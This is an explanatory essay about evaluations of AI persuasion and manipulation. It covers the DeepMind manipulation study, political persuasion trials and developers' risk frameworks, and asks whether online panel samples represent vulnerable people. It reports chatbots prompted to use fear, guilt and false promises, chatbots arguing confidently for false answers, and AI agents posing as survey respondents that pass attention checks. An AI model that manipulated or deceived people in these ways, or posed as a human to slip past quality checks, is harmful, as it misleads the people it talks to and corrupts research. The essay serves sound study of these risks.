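# Whose Susceptibility Should Evaluations of AI Persuasion and Deception Measure?

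## What do evaluations of AI persuasion and deception measure?

An evaluation of AI persuasion is an experiment that estimates how much an AI system, usually a chatbot, can change what people believe or do. AI companies and academic researchers run these experiments because a chatbot that argues well could help someone mislead voters, sell bad investments or talk people out of their savings. Most of the experiments draw their participants from online panels of people who have signed up to do paid studies. The samples rarely include people who have already lost money to a scammer or whose memory is failing. How much their absence matters depends partly on what the experiments measure.

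Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. A chatbot can persuade by setting out the evidence for a vaccine or by frightening people away from it. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning, for instance by inventing a deadline so that a buyer has no time to think. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, as when a chatbot poses as the fraud department of someone's bank. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats deception as a special case of manipulation, and manipulation as a subset of persuasion. It excludes coercion, which removes a person's options by force, and nudging, which changes how the options are presented.

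It is less clear whether manipulation must end badly to count as manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues define it by its method. They treat bypassing someone's reasoning as a harm in itself (a "process harm"), and an "outcome harm" follows only if the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, presents the same research to a general audience but includes the bad result in the definition. King compares two AI models giving health advice, one that supplies facts to help someone choose well and one that uses fear to push the person into a harmful choice.

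The two harms need separate measurements. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. A chatbot that plays on fear or guilt in 30 of every 100 replies has a propensity of 30%. Efficacy is how often or how much people change their beliefs or behaviour, compared with a control group. A chatbot that never manipulates anyone can still have high efficacy by arguing well.

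### How a typical test runs

The DeepMind study, which covered 10,101 people, follows the usual sequence. The researchers recruit participants through crowdworking platforms. In the experiments on public policy, each participant first rates their opinion of a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third are then randomly assigned to a control group, which turns over cards with short statements about the policy. The rest discuss it for at least five exchanges with a chatbot that has the hidden goal of persuading them to take one side. One version of the chatbot has instructions to use particular manipulative tactics, while the other has only the goal and an instruction not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.

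Afterwards everyone marks the scale again. If a chatbot argued for the policy, a participant who moved from 60 to 90 counts as having a strengthened belief, while one who moved from 40 to 70 counts as having flipped.

Participants risk nothing by moving a slider, so the researchers also measure behaviour. They offer each participant a petition that matches their final opinion, and then a chance to donate part of a bonus ($3 in the United States) to a civic non-profit. In the finance experiments, participants divide an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, and may stake a small bonus on the result. In the health experiments, they can trade some of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The non-profits, funds and supplements are fictional, which the researchers explain at the end in a debriefing with a video and a compulsory quiz. Akbulut and colleagues say they keep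 the stakes low mainly because inflicting real harm in order to measure it would be unethical. As a result, the experiments use a bonus of a few dollars as a proxy for much larger stakes, such as a pension.

Efficacy is the gap between the groups. If 40% of the people who talked to the chatbot signed the petition and 25% of those who read the cards did, the gap is 15 percentage points. The DeepMind researchers would report it as an odds ratio of 2, which is the odds of signing in the chatbot group (40 to 60) divided by the odds in the card group (25 to 75). Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, the groups should be alike in other respects, so the researchers can attribute the gap to the chatbot. Statisticians call the difference that an intervention causes, compared with a control, a treatment effect.

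The size of the effect depends on what the control group does. The cards in the DeepMind study were one-sided too, so the study measured what a conversation adds to slanted reading material. The same chatbot would probably show a larger effect if the control group had nothing to read. On one health measure, the chatbot without manipulative instructions did worse than the cards.

To measure propensity, the researchers had a second language model check the transcripts of the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false promises. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version with manipulative instructions and in 8.8% of replies from the other. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how far they moved people on policy. In finance and health, the version with manipulative instructions did better on some measures but not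 on others. Counting tactics is cheap and requires no sample of the public, but on this evidence it cannot replace testing a model on people.

Akbulut and colleagues call manipulation "dyadic", meaning that it involves two parties and succeeds only if a person changes their mind. Efficacy therefore depends on both the model and the person. If a chatbot persuades 10% of one group and 30% of another, a study with equal numbers from each would report 20%, which describes neither group. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because it makes the chatbot users similar to the comparison group who read cards, but doesn't make either group similar to people outside the study. An evaluation's target population is the group it is meant to draw a conclusion about, and the score applies to that group only if its members respond roughly as the participants did.

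The DeepMind results give some reason to doubt that responses are so uniform. On every measure, in all three subject areas, outcomes differed between at least two of the three countries, and India differed from Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. But these tests pooled people across the experimental conditions, so part of the difference may come from how readily people in each country sign petitions or give up a bonus in the first place, rather than from how they respond to AI.

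### The person AI helps and the person AI influences

A scam that uses AI involves at least two people, an operator who uses the AI and a target the operator tries to deceive. Studies of AI risk examine both, often under similar headings, but a sample suited to studying operators is wrong for studying targets, and vice versa.

Research on operators measures uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with AI than without it. If a scammer can write five convincing emails an hour alone and twenty with a chatbot, the chatbot has quadrupled the scammer's output. Most work on uplift concerns weapons and hacking. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, sets one threshold at a model that gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. To test for that, researchers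 need participants who resemble would-be attackers, not the people the weapon might kill. The "target population" of an uplift study therefore means the operators, not the people they target.

In a test of persuasive efficacy, the participants stand in for the people whom the AI influences. The DeepMind experiments have no human operator. Instead, the researchers give the chatbot hidden instructions, which are the same for every participant in a given condition and task. Researchers can use this design to measure how people respond to a chatbot instructed to influence them, but not how much more a real scammer would achieve by using one, since that also depends on the scammer's skill, patience and access to potential victims.

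### Reaching people and winning them over

The list of telephone numbers matters because a scam has to arrive before it can work. Exposure is the chance that an attempt reaches a person at all. Susceptibility is the chance that a person complies once an attempt has reached them. Together they give the number of victims:

victims = people reached × share who comply

A scammer might use AI to phone people in a city of 100,000, pretending to be a grandchild in trouble. If the calls reach 20,000 residents, exposure is 20%, and if 1% of them send money, there are 200 victims. If automation then lets the scammer reach 40,000 people with the same script, the number of victims doubles to 400, though nobody has become easier to fool. A more convincing voice that raised compliance from 1% to 2%, with no extra calls, would also produce 400 victims.

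An efficacy test could detect the better voice but not the extra calls, because the researchers deliver the attempt to every participant and pay them to stay for the conversation. Outside the laboratory, many people would hang up or never answer. King warns that behaviour in the controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour in the world, and the guaranteed audience is one reason it may not.

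Keeping exposure and susceptibility apart also guards against the mistake of assuming that a group with more fraud victims is more susceptible. Suppose scammers reach 5% of one group, of whom 2% comply, and 30% of another, of whom 1% comply. Per 10,000 people, the first group has 10 victims and the second has 30, even though people in the second group are half as likely to comply when scammers reach them.

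Susceptibility is also different from efficacy. If 1% of people fall for an AI caller and 0.8% would have fallen for a human caller with the same story, susceptibility to the AI call is 1%, but the AI adds only 0.2 percentage points. A group can be highly susceptible to all kinds of scams and still show a small AI effect.

### What developers do with the results

Developers can use efficacy scores to compare models, such as a new release with the one before it. An unrepresentative sample may not distort this comparison much. If similar people talk to both models, the more persuasive model will probably score higher, unless the other model's style happens to suit that audience. Developers also use test results to decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, a level of capability at which the company has said in advance that it will take extra precautions. That decision depends on the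 size of the effect as well as the ranking, so a sample that is unusually hard or easy to persuade could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

In December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It removed persuasion in April 2025, announcing the change in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The revised framework prioritises risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy, but the announcement does not specify which of these conditions persuasion fails. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its published rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested to Fortune (2025) that the company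 might now be treating persuasion as a question for society and regulators instead of a core risk.

In May 2026 OpenAI took up manipulation again in a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, and the only one without numbered tiers of capability, so no efficacy score could put an OpenAI model over a published threshold. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing before it. The company's examples are influence operations and interference in elections, not scams against individuals, and its definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Fraud that takes a few thousand dollars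 each from many unconnected people fits neither the examples nor the definition well.

OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company said it would develop the framework further, with an emphasis on monitoring, alignment and security, and did not mention persuasion. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it still used the existing framework to classify a new model.

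Anthropic also works with two documents. The first, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is voluntary, and version 3.4 took effect in July. In the revision log that Anthropic had published by late May, the thresholds under discussion concern weapons and the automation of AI research, and persuasion does not appear. Anthropic published the second, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025 to satisfy regulators, and it does cover harmful manipulation. Anthropic says the framework includes a tiered system for evaluating what its models can do in each category of risk.

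Google DeepMind (2025) introduced an explicit threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A spokesperson told Axios that the company had developed a new set of evaluations with human participants to track the capability. King explains that Google based its manipulation testing of Gemini 3 Pro on these evaluations. The threshold's current wording is in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April 2026. A model reaches "harmful manipulation level 1" if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this could reasonably be expected to result in severe harm beyond what would occur in a world without generative AI. Google labels the level exploratory and says that it may change substantially.

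Google takes several steps between a test result and a decision. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, it runs "early warning evaluations", with an alert threshold set to flag when a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If a model triggers the alert, Google examines it more closely, with outside experts if necessary, and makes a response plan. The plan may only adjust the alert threshold if Google judges the risks acceptable and the critical level still distant. If a model has reached the critical level, Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, which an internal governance body must approve before outside release.

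Those decisions depend partly on how much the beliefs and behaviour of an experiment's participants changed. Google's threshold refers to high-stakes contexts, so the DeepMind researchers ran tests in policy, finance and health. The threshold does not specify whose beliefs and behaviour have to change, or in what share of people.

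## Who has taken part in these evaluations so far?

Google's threshold does not specify whose beliefs and behaviour have to change, so in practice the evaluations have measured whoever signed up for the experiments. Nearly all of these participants were online panel members, mostly in Britain and the United States, and some were university students. The samples include older people, but sometimes very few. One American sample of 274 had about a dozen people aged 65 or over. The large trials checked that participants were paying attention, but their reports do not describe any test for cognitive impairment.

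### The DeepMind experiments

The DeepMind study consists of nine experiments, covering three subjects in each of three countries. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 3,590 people in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. Of these, 3,603 did the policy task, 3,309 the finance task and 3,189 the health task. The researchers adapted the materials to each country. Indian participants, for example, discussed farm subsidies or the status of gig workers, while British participants discussed high-speed rail or taxes on private schools. The chatbot ran on Gemini 3 Pro.

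The table gives two results for each subject. The first is the share of people who switched to the side that the chatbot or the cards argued for, counting only those who started on the other side. The second is the share who gave up or risked some of their bonus.

| Outcome | Chatbot told to use manipulative tactics | Chatbot told only to persuade | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
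| Policy: donated to a non-profit | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: switched funds | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: staked a bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: switched supplements | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The chatbot had its largest effects in finance. Among people who already leaned towards the fund it was promoting, 49% moved much further towards it after talking to the manipulative version, compared with 17% of those who read the cards. The effect on whether people staked their bonus was smaller. After talking to the manipulative version, 62% of people (713 of 1,144) staked it, compared with 52% of card readers (531 of 1,020), an odds ratio of 1.52. In policy and health, the differences in what people did with their bonus were small enough to be due to chance.

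Even the finance result is hard to translate into a risk of fraud. Participants in Britain and the United States could stake a bonus of one pound or one dollar, which they believed could double or halve. They were betting on their own final allocation, whichever fund it favoured, so someone who ignored the chatbot's advice and then staked the bonus also counted towards the result. Talking a decision over may simply make people more confident in it. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the conversation helped participants engage with the technical details more deeply than the cards did.

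In health, the chatbot without manipulative instructions switched fewer people than the cards did, though this difference could also be due to chance. Participants found the health chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable than the others, which the researchers think may be a side effect of its safety training. The health cards also had an advantage because they presented their arguments as reviews from a focus group and moved people more than the cards in the other two subjects.

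The paper breaks its sample down by country and subject, but not by age, so a reader can't tell how many of the 10,101 participants were over 70. The researchers asked about attitudes to AI and gave the finance group three standard questions on interest, inflation and diversification. They could have used the finance answers to test whether people with a weaker grasp of finance were easier to influence, but the paper reports no such comparison. It leaves techniques that exploit "vulnerable populations" to future work. The researchers say they aim to release their data, which would help if the data include ages.

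The researchers barred participants from leaving the browser window so that they could not look up the fictional non-profits. This may have made everybody easier to fool, because outside the laboratory a cautious person might search for a charity's name or ring a relative before donating.

### Trials of political persuasion

Early tests of AI persuasion either had people read written arguments or involved no people. Participants in Anthropic's 2024 study read short texts, and *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that Claude 3 Opus wrote arguments about as persuasive as those by humans. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, one model tried to persuade another to pay it. Most recent trials had a person talk with a model, usually about politics.

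*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, 2025), has the largest set of participants. The team, which included staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. Through Prolific, an online panel, it recruited adults in the UK who were fluent in English and passed a short writing test. The paper reports 76,977 participants, but this total counts some people more than once. Prolific's account records show 42,357 different people.

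Each person talked with one of 19 models about a political issue and gave a rating from 0 to 100 before and after, as in the DeepMind study. They could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the persuasive conversations lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes on average. The control group had no persuasive conversation. An earlier version of the paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), reports an average effect of 9.4 points, and 15.9 points for the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions. Roughly 40% of the effect remained when the researchers followed up a month later with people who had talked to GPT-4o.

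Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues acknowledge that they used a convenience sample (people who were easy to reach) but argue that this matters little. Their main results barely changed when they reweighted the sample to match the UK population in age, sex and education. In earlier research, treatments that had larger effects on crowdworkers also tended to have larger effects in nationally representative samples. The researchers therefore expect their comparisons, such as which prompt persuades best, to hold for other people even if the exact effect sizes do not.

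The reweighted results are good evidence about the kinds of older people who join Prolific. If a sample has 20 people over 75 but would have 100 if it matched the population, weighting counts each of the 20 five times. It cannot add people who would never join a panel or who would fail the writing test.

Later political trials have been similar in size. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an August 2025 experiment with 12,988 people from Prolific. Some talked to one of four models, while others watched a video, up to a minute long, of a human advocate. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which had 14,779 participants, chatbots tried to get people to sign real British petitions. The control group chatted with a model about a neutral subject such as fluoride or recycling.

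### Where experts come in

Several of these studies involve experts, but seldom as the people being persuaded. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the experts do the persuading. The researchers set AI models against 132 ordinary Prolific members and 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and a group of professional fundraisers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters had weeks to prepare, and all the experts competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

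The AI was more persuasive than every group. On a 100-point scale, it moved opinions by about 14 points more than a control conversation on a neutral subject, compared with 8.3 points for the debaters and 6.9 for the fundraisers. Coaching 43 of the debaters with the help of the same AI brought their figure to 9.7. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write messages of human length at human speed. In a separate experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control, and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

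The audience, however, came from the usual source, Prolific. It consisted of 6,923 adults who were fluent in English and were paid about £12 an hour. In the three experiments on opinions, 4,055 people had 16,088 conversations, about four each. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that people who would not opt into such conversations may respond differently. Their trial is strong evidence that AI can outdo professionals at persuading this audience. A different experiment would be needed to show whether professionals are harder to persuade than pensioners.

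Experts also serve as raters. Akbulut and colleagues consulted university professors who study manipulation and influence to choose the eight tactics that their automated judge looks for. Between two and five of these experts then labelled each item in a set of clear examples, and the judge's labels matched theirs about 95% of the time. On a harder set of borderline cases, labelled by people without that expertise, the judge's accuracy fell to 57%. Experts who reviewed a small sample of the hard cases agreed with the judge more than with the lay raters, but only slightly more than chance, so the judge's scores are least certain for subtle cases.

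Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used experts in a similar way, hiring two professional fact-checkers to test the automated system that scored the accuracy of their chatbots' claims. The fact-checkers' ratings correlated closely with the system's. Neither the fact-checkers nor the professors took part as targets, so their expertise helps measure what the chatbot says but does not show who would believe it.

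Developers also employ red-teamers, specialists who try to make a model misbehave. Because red-teamers are looking for bad behaviour, they, like the subjects of an uplift study, can't stand in for an unsuspecting person who picks up the phone.

### How old are the participants?

Panel samples are not always young. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations about feminism, recruited 616 people from Prolific, whose average age was 46.4. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of manipulative tactics in language models, recruited 500 people from Prolific aged 18 to 83, but almost 60% were between 26 and 35. The researchers had asked for people interested in seeking advice from an AI. More than half of the participants used AI daily or almost daily, and only 0.6% had never used it.

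*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) studied whether a short training exercise affects how people respond to AI persuasion. About 61% of its 274 participants were between 25 and 44, and 4.4%, or about a dozen people, were 65 or over. The study divided participants among three scenarios and assigned 76 of them to a human version of MakeMePay. If the older participants were spread evenly, about three were in that group, far too few to estimate how older people respond when a chatbot asks for money.

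Other researchers have tried to match the population more closely. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, describe their 3,300 participants as nationally representative of American adults. They tested companion chatbots that respond to a goodbye with guilt or a hint of something left unsaid, and found that these messages increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. A sample like this should include older people in roughly the right proportion, which partly addresses the worry about panels. It would probably still include few people with dementia, who would need to find the study, follow the instructions and give consent. Reuters tested older people more directly by sending AI-written phishing emails to older volunteers.

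*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how far people follow an AI adviser. The first two had some of the youngest participants in these evaluations, psychology undergraduates with an average age of 21. The students answered 30 two-option questions on science, logic, probability and facts, then discussed five of them with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or false. The fifth was always a question they felt unsure about, and the chatbot always disagreed with them.

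In the first experiment, where students learned the correct answer after each conversation, 79% adopted the chatbot's answer to the fifth question. Among those who had just seen the chatbot argue for four wrong answers in a row, 61% still did. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have changed their answers by chance, because they were so unsure to begin with. False answers were about as persuasive as true ones.

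Neither of these experiments had a control group without the chatbot, so the percentages are not efficacy scores in the usual sense. They do show that being young and at university offers little protection against a confident adviser when the question is hard. Jones and colleagues did not recruit any people of 75 for these experiments, so we don't know whether they would have done better or worse.

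### Whom the checks remove

Checks that exclude participants who click through a study without reading it, and whose careless answers can hide a real effect, may also exclude people who are trying hard but struggling. Jones and colleagues mixed three very easy questions, such as whether "strawberry" contains two or three r's, in with the difficult ones and excluded anyone who got even one of the three wrong. Across the two student experiments, they recruited 284 people and excluded 33, including 19 who failed this check and ten who answered too quickly on average.

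*Train Yourself as an LLM* lost far more participants. Of the 469 who began, 156 dropped out or failed the first attention check, and another 37 failed the second. After two further exclusions, 58% of those who began remained. The study had admitted only people who had completed at least ten earlier studies on Prolific and had an approval rate of 85% or higher.

In the trials of AI against experts, GPT-4 assessed whether participants were engaged enough to continue, and the software ended any conversation in which either side was inactive for four minutes. Four minutes is plenty of time for most people to type a reply, but perhaps not for someone who loses track and has to reread the conversation.

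None of the checks in the table below is a clinical test. Some people with mild cognitive impairment would pass them all, and those who failed because of a poor memory would look the same in the data as people who weren't paying attention. Without a separate test of memory or thinking, researchers can't tell how many people with impairments they removed or kept.

| Study | Recruitment | Ages | Cognitive screening | Outcome |
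|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | 10,101 crowdworkers in Britain, the US and India | No breakdown in the paper | Quiz on the rules of the investment task | 62% staked a bonus after the manipulative chatbot, 52% after cards |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | 42,357 people in the UK, from Prolific | 18 and over | Short writing test | Opinions moved 9.4 points on average |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | 6,923 people from Prolific | 18 and over | Engagement check by GPT-4 | AI moved opinions about 14 points, expert persuaders 7 to 10 |
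| Jones and colleagues, first two experiments | 251 psychology undergraduates | Averages of 21.6 and 21.3 | Three easy questions and a minimum response time | 79% adopted the chatbot's answer to the last question in the first experiment |
| *Train Yourself as an LLM* | 274 people in the US, from Prolific | 4.4% aged 65 or over | Two attention checks | Responses to persuasion in donation, payment and hotel scenarios |

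## How do online panel members differ from the public?

A typical persuasion experiment includes only people who are online, join a panel, choose that particular study, pass its checks and stay to the end. Each stage loses some people, which distorts the result only if they would have responded differently from those who remain. A sample therefore doesn't have to resemble the public to give an accurate result, and matching the public in age and sex doesn't guarantee one.

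### Getting online and joining a panel

The first people an online panel misses are those who don't use the internet, or use it too little to come across the panel. Bran Knowles of Lancaster University, as described in AlphaGalileo's *New findings shed new light on ageing and the 'digital divide'*, found that education, employment and cognitive ability play a central role in how often older people go online. If people with weaker cognition are easier to deceive, leaving them out lowers measured susceptibility. This hardly matters for a chatbot on a website, which people who are never online won't encounter, but it does matter for an AI voice that can call a landline.

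People who join online panels are a much narrower group. Most of the evidence on how they differ from the public comes from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid tasks that many researchers used before they moved to Prolific and similar services. *Are Mechanical Turk worker samples representative of health status and health behaviors* compared 984 MTurk workers with a national sample of Americans. The workers were 19.9 years younger on average. Half had finished college, compared with a quarter of the public, and 78% had jobs, compared with 49%. Yet they were less likely to earn more than $75,000.

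Few MTurk workers are over 60. The share is 5.8% in the database of CloudResearch, a company that finds participants for researchers, according to its guide *Recruiting Older Adults Online*. *Online panels in social science research* puts the share at 3.3%. About 80,000 to 85,000 MTurk workers are active in a year, so if older workers are as active as the rest, researchers can recruit from only about 2,600 to 4,900 people over 60.

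Those few may not resemble other people of their age. Ogletree and Katz (2021, *International Journal of Aging & Human Development*) compared older MTurk workers with participants in the Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey that uses a probability sample, in which every member of the population had a known chance of selection. The two groups differed substantially on measures of health and cognition, most of all in verbal fluency (how quickly people can produce words) and reasoning by analogy. Ogletree and Katz warn against generalising from older MTurk workers to older people in general.

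Munger, Luca and colleagues report that everyone recruited through MTurk scored above a level of digital literacy that many internet users fall below. This probably lowers measured susceptibility to online fraud, because people who know how phishing works should be harder to fool with a phishing email. It may make no difference to whether an argument about rail policy persuades them. In *Accessibility and Generalizability*, Munger, Gopal and colleagues (2021) repeated two Facebook experiments with older participants, and the effects varied by age and digital literacy in only one of them.

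### Choosing the study

Panel members choose which studies to take part in, and researchers can narrow the choice further. The American participants in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, for example, were interested in getting advice from AI, and over half used it daily or almost daily. On average, the 488 people in the final sample rated their own AI literacy at 4.08 out of 5. About 57% had at least a bachelor's degree, and only three people had not finished high school. Fourteen were aged 66 or over. (The paper's text puts almost 60% of participants between 26 and 35, but its table shows that this share covers everyone from 26 to 45.)

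Familiarity with AI could increase or decrease a person's susceptibility. Someone who knows that chatbots make things up may check their claims, while someone who asks a chatbot for advice every day may be used to following it. These participants trusted AI slightly more than they trusted other people, with average ratings of 3.60 and 3.18. High self-ratings of AI literacy may also reflect confidence rather than knowledge.

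People who would never ask a chatbot for advice are almost absent from online panels. A chatbot can rarely persuade people who refuse to talk to it, so leaving them out raises measured susceptibility. It is unknown whether the effect of AI literacy outweighs this.

### Experienced participants

Many panel members take part in studies repeatedly. Prolific has about 200,000 active users, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. The trials of political chatbots by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues alone used 42,357 of its members. If most of those people are still active, roughly one in five active Prolific users worldwide has taken part in an AI persuasion experiment.

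Researchers who deceive participants and then debrief them, as in the DeepMind study, also teach them to expect deception. Jones and colleagues told their students in the consent form that the study required some deception. More specific warnings can have a large effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, some participants saw labels in the chat window that identified the chatbot's manipulative tactics. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than those of participants who saw no labels. A vague memory of past debriefings must have a much weaker effect than a label shown during the chat, but it should also lower measured susceptibility.

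Approval ratings may have the opposite effect. Researchers on Prolific approve or reject each person's work, and the DISARM team admitted only people with a rating of at least 90%. Members who want to protect their rating have a reason to be agreeable, perhaps even to a chatbot they think is on the researcher's side. Nobody knows whether this effect is stronger than that of practised suspicion.

Payment also changes how people behave during the experiment. A participant paid $14 an hour, the rate in the DISARM study, will read messages that they might delete at home, which gives a good argument more chance to work. Tactics that rely on hurry or distraction may work less well, because the researchers are paying the participant to concentrate.

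Small stakes could also bias the results in either direction. In the DeepMind finance task, a British participant who staked the whole £1 bonus could lose at most 50 pence. People may gamble 50 pence for fun when they would never gamble their savings, which makes them look more susceptible than they are. But the chance to turn £1 into £2 can't produce the greed or panic that fraudsters rely on, which makes participants look less susceptible.

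### Checks and dropouts

Attention checks can remove almost nobody or a large part of the sample. Only 12 of the 1,086 people who started the MTurk health survey failed its attention check, while *Train Yourself as an LLM* lost a third of its participants at or before the first check. Some people who fail are trying to pay attention. Justin Sulik, a researcher in Munich quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (2026), points out that a momentary lapse is easy to have "despite trying really hard".

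Without checks, careless answers distort estimates of rare events the most. Suppose that 2% of people would really send money to a scammer, and that 5% of a sample tick yes or no at random. The honest participants contribute 1.9 percentage points and the random tickers 2.5, so the study reports 4.4%, more than double the true rate. This kind of error may explain why a 2020 survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suggested that Americans were drinking bleach to ward off COVID-19. Attempts to repeat the survey revealed serious problems with the data. A control group helps because random ticking inflates the figure in both groups, but the ticking also makes the difference between the groups slightly too small.

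Quality checks lower inflated estimates of how many people comply, and raise the measured effect of the AI by removing people who never read its messages. They may also remove the people who are easiest to persuade. Jones and colleagues found that participants who enjoy thinking hard, a trait called "need for cognition", were best able to resist persuasion. If such people also pass more checks, the remaining sample will be more resistant than the public. However, *Comparing Data Collected on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to National Surveys* (2022) reports that quality checks generally brought MTurk samples closer to the national population, although differences in mental health remained. The net effect of the checks on measured susceptibility is unknown, and probably depends on how hard they are to pass.

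The comprehension quiz in the DeepMind finance task was harder than most. It had three questions about the bonus, each with four possible answers. For one, participants had to work out how much they would receive in total if they left the bonus invested and the return was 14%. To get the right answer, $3 in the American version, they had to find 14% in a table of thresholds, see that the invested dollar would double, and add the dollar they were already guaranteed. Akbulut and colleagues say the quiz was meant to ensure that people understood the task, but they don't say whether those who failed had to try again, left the study or carried on.

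Participants learned about the bonus, and so took the quiz, after they had talked to the chatbot or read the cards. If the researchers then excluded people who failed it, the groups may no longer have been alike, despite the random assignment.

With 3,309 finance participants, each of the three groups should have had about 1,103 people, but the results cover 1,144 and 1,145 in the two chatbot groups and only 1,020 in the card group. Random assignment with equal odds would produce a card group that small well under 1% of the time, and the policy and health groups were much closer in size. The paper doesn't explain the gap. The quiz, people leaving early, or a quirk in how the software assigned participants might account for it. If the missing people were poor with numbers and easy to steer, the finance results understate susceptibility, but the published figures don't show whether they were.

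Panel members lose little by leaving a study early. In the MTurk health survey, 65 people (6%) did not finish. Wary people also leave when a conversation starts to feel wrong, so those who stay in a persuasion experiment may be easier to persuade, which would raise measured susceptibility. If the people who leave are mostly tired or confused, measured susceptibility could fall instead.

### Answers written by AI

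Some respondents who finish a survey may be AI agents rather than people. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that completes surveys on its own. The software gives the agent a persona with an age, income and level of education, supplies its earlier answers, and types its replies key by key with plausible typos. In one run, the agent had the persona of an 88-year-old grandmother and answered that she spent no time at children's sports events because her own children had grown up. In 6,000 trials, the agent passed 99.8% of standard attention checks.

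Recruiting more older people online is difficult because an AI agent or a dishonest 30-year-old can claim a place reserved for someone over 80. Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, held video interviews with MTurk respondents whose answers looked automated, and found that they were real people, many of them posing as Americans. When shown pictures of objects such as an aubergine, 96% of the problematic respondents used the Indian English name, such as "brinjal", instead of the American one.

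Westwood showed that an agent can pass as a person but did not show that many do. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing a single check is much easier than building a credible history on a panel that verifies identities and looks for odd patterns. Of the five researchers, one works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

Estimates of how many survey responses come from AI agents vary widely. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covered 5,200 respondents on ten platforms and found agents in 11% to 16% of MTurk responses and in 1% or fewer elsewhere. Prolific paid for the study and built the detection tool. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the study used participants with high approval ratings, and Westwood objects that outside researchers cannot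 test the tool.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, used different tests for AI agents and got higher figures. About 6% of respondents on Prolific and 40% on MTurk failed, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. If humans on Prolific fail as often as the people tested in person, agents may make up about 4% of Prolific respondents, compared with at most 1% in the study that Prolific funded.

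Real people who have a chatbot write their answers are probably a more common problem. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34.3% of a Prolific sample reported using AI to answer open-ended questions. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* rates text-heavy tasks as the most at risk, and most persuasion experiments are written conversations, so in the worst case one chatbot is arguing with another.

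The direction of the error depends on who or what is answering. A participant who pastes in replies without reading the argument will barely change their views, which makes the AI look less persuasive. An agent that infers what the researcher hopes to find and answers accordingly, as Westwood's could, makes the AI look more persuasive.

### The case for panels

Panels remain popular because the alternatives are slow and expensive, and some are worse. Westwood suggests going back to student samples and to recruiting people by address if AI makes online surveys untrustworthy. Using students would worsen the shortage of older participants, and a trial with tens of thousands of conversations would be very hard to run by post.

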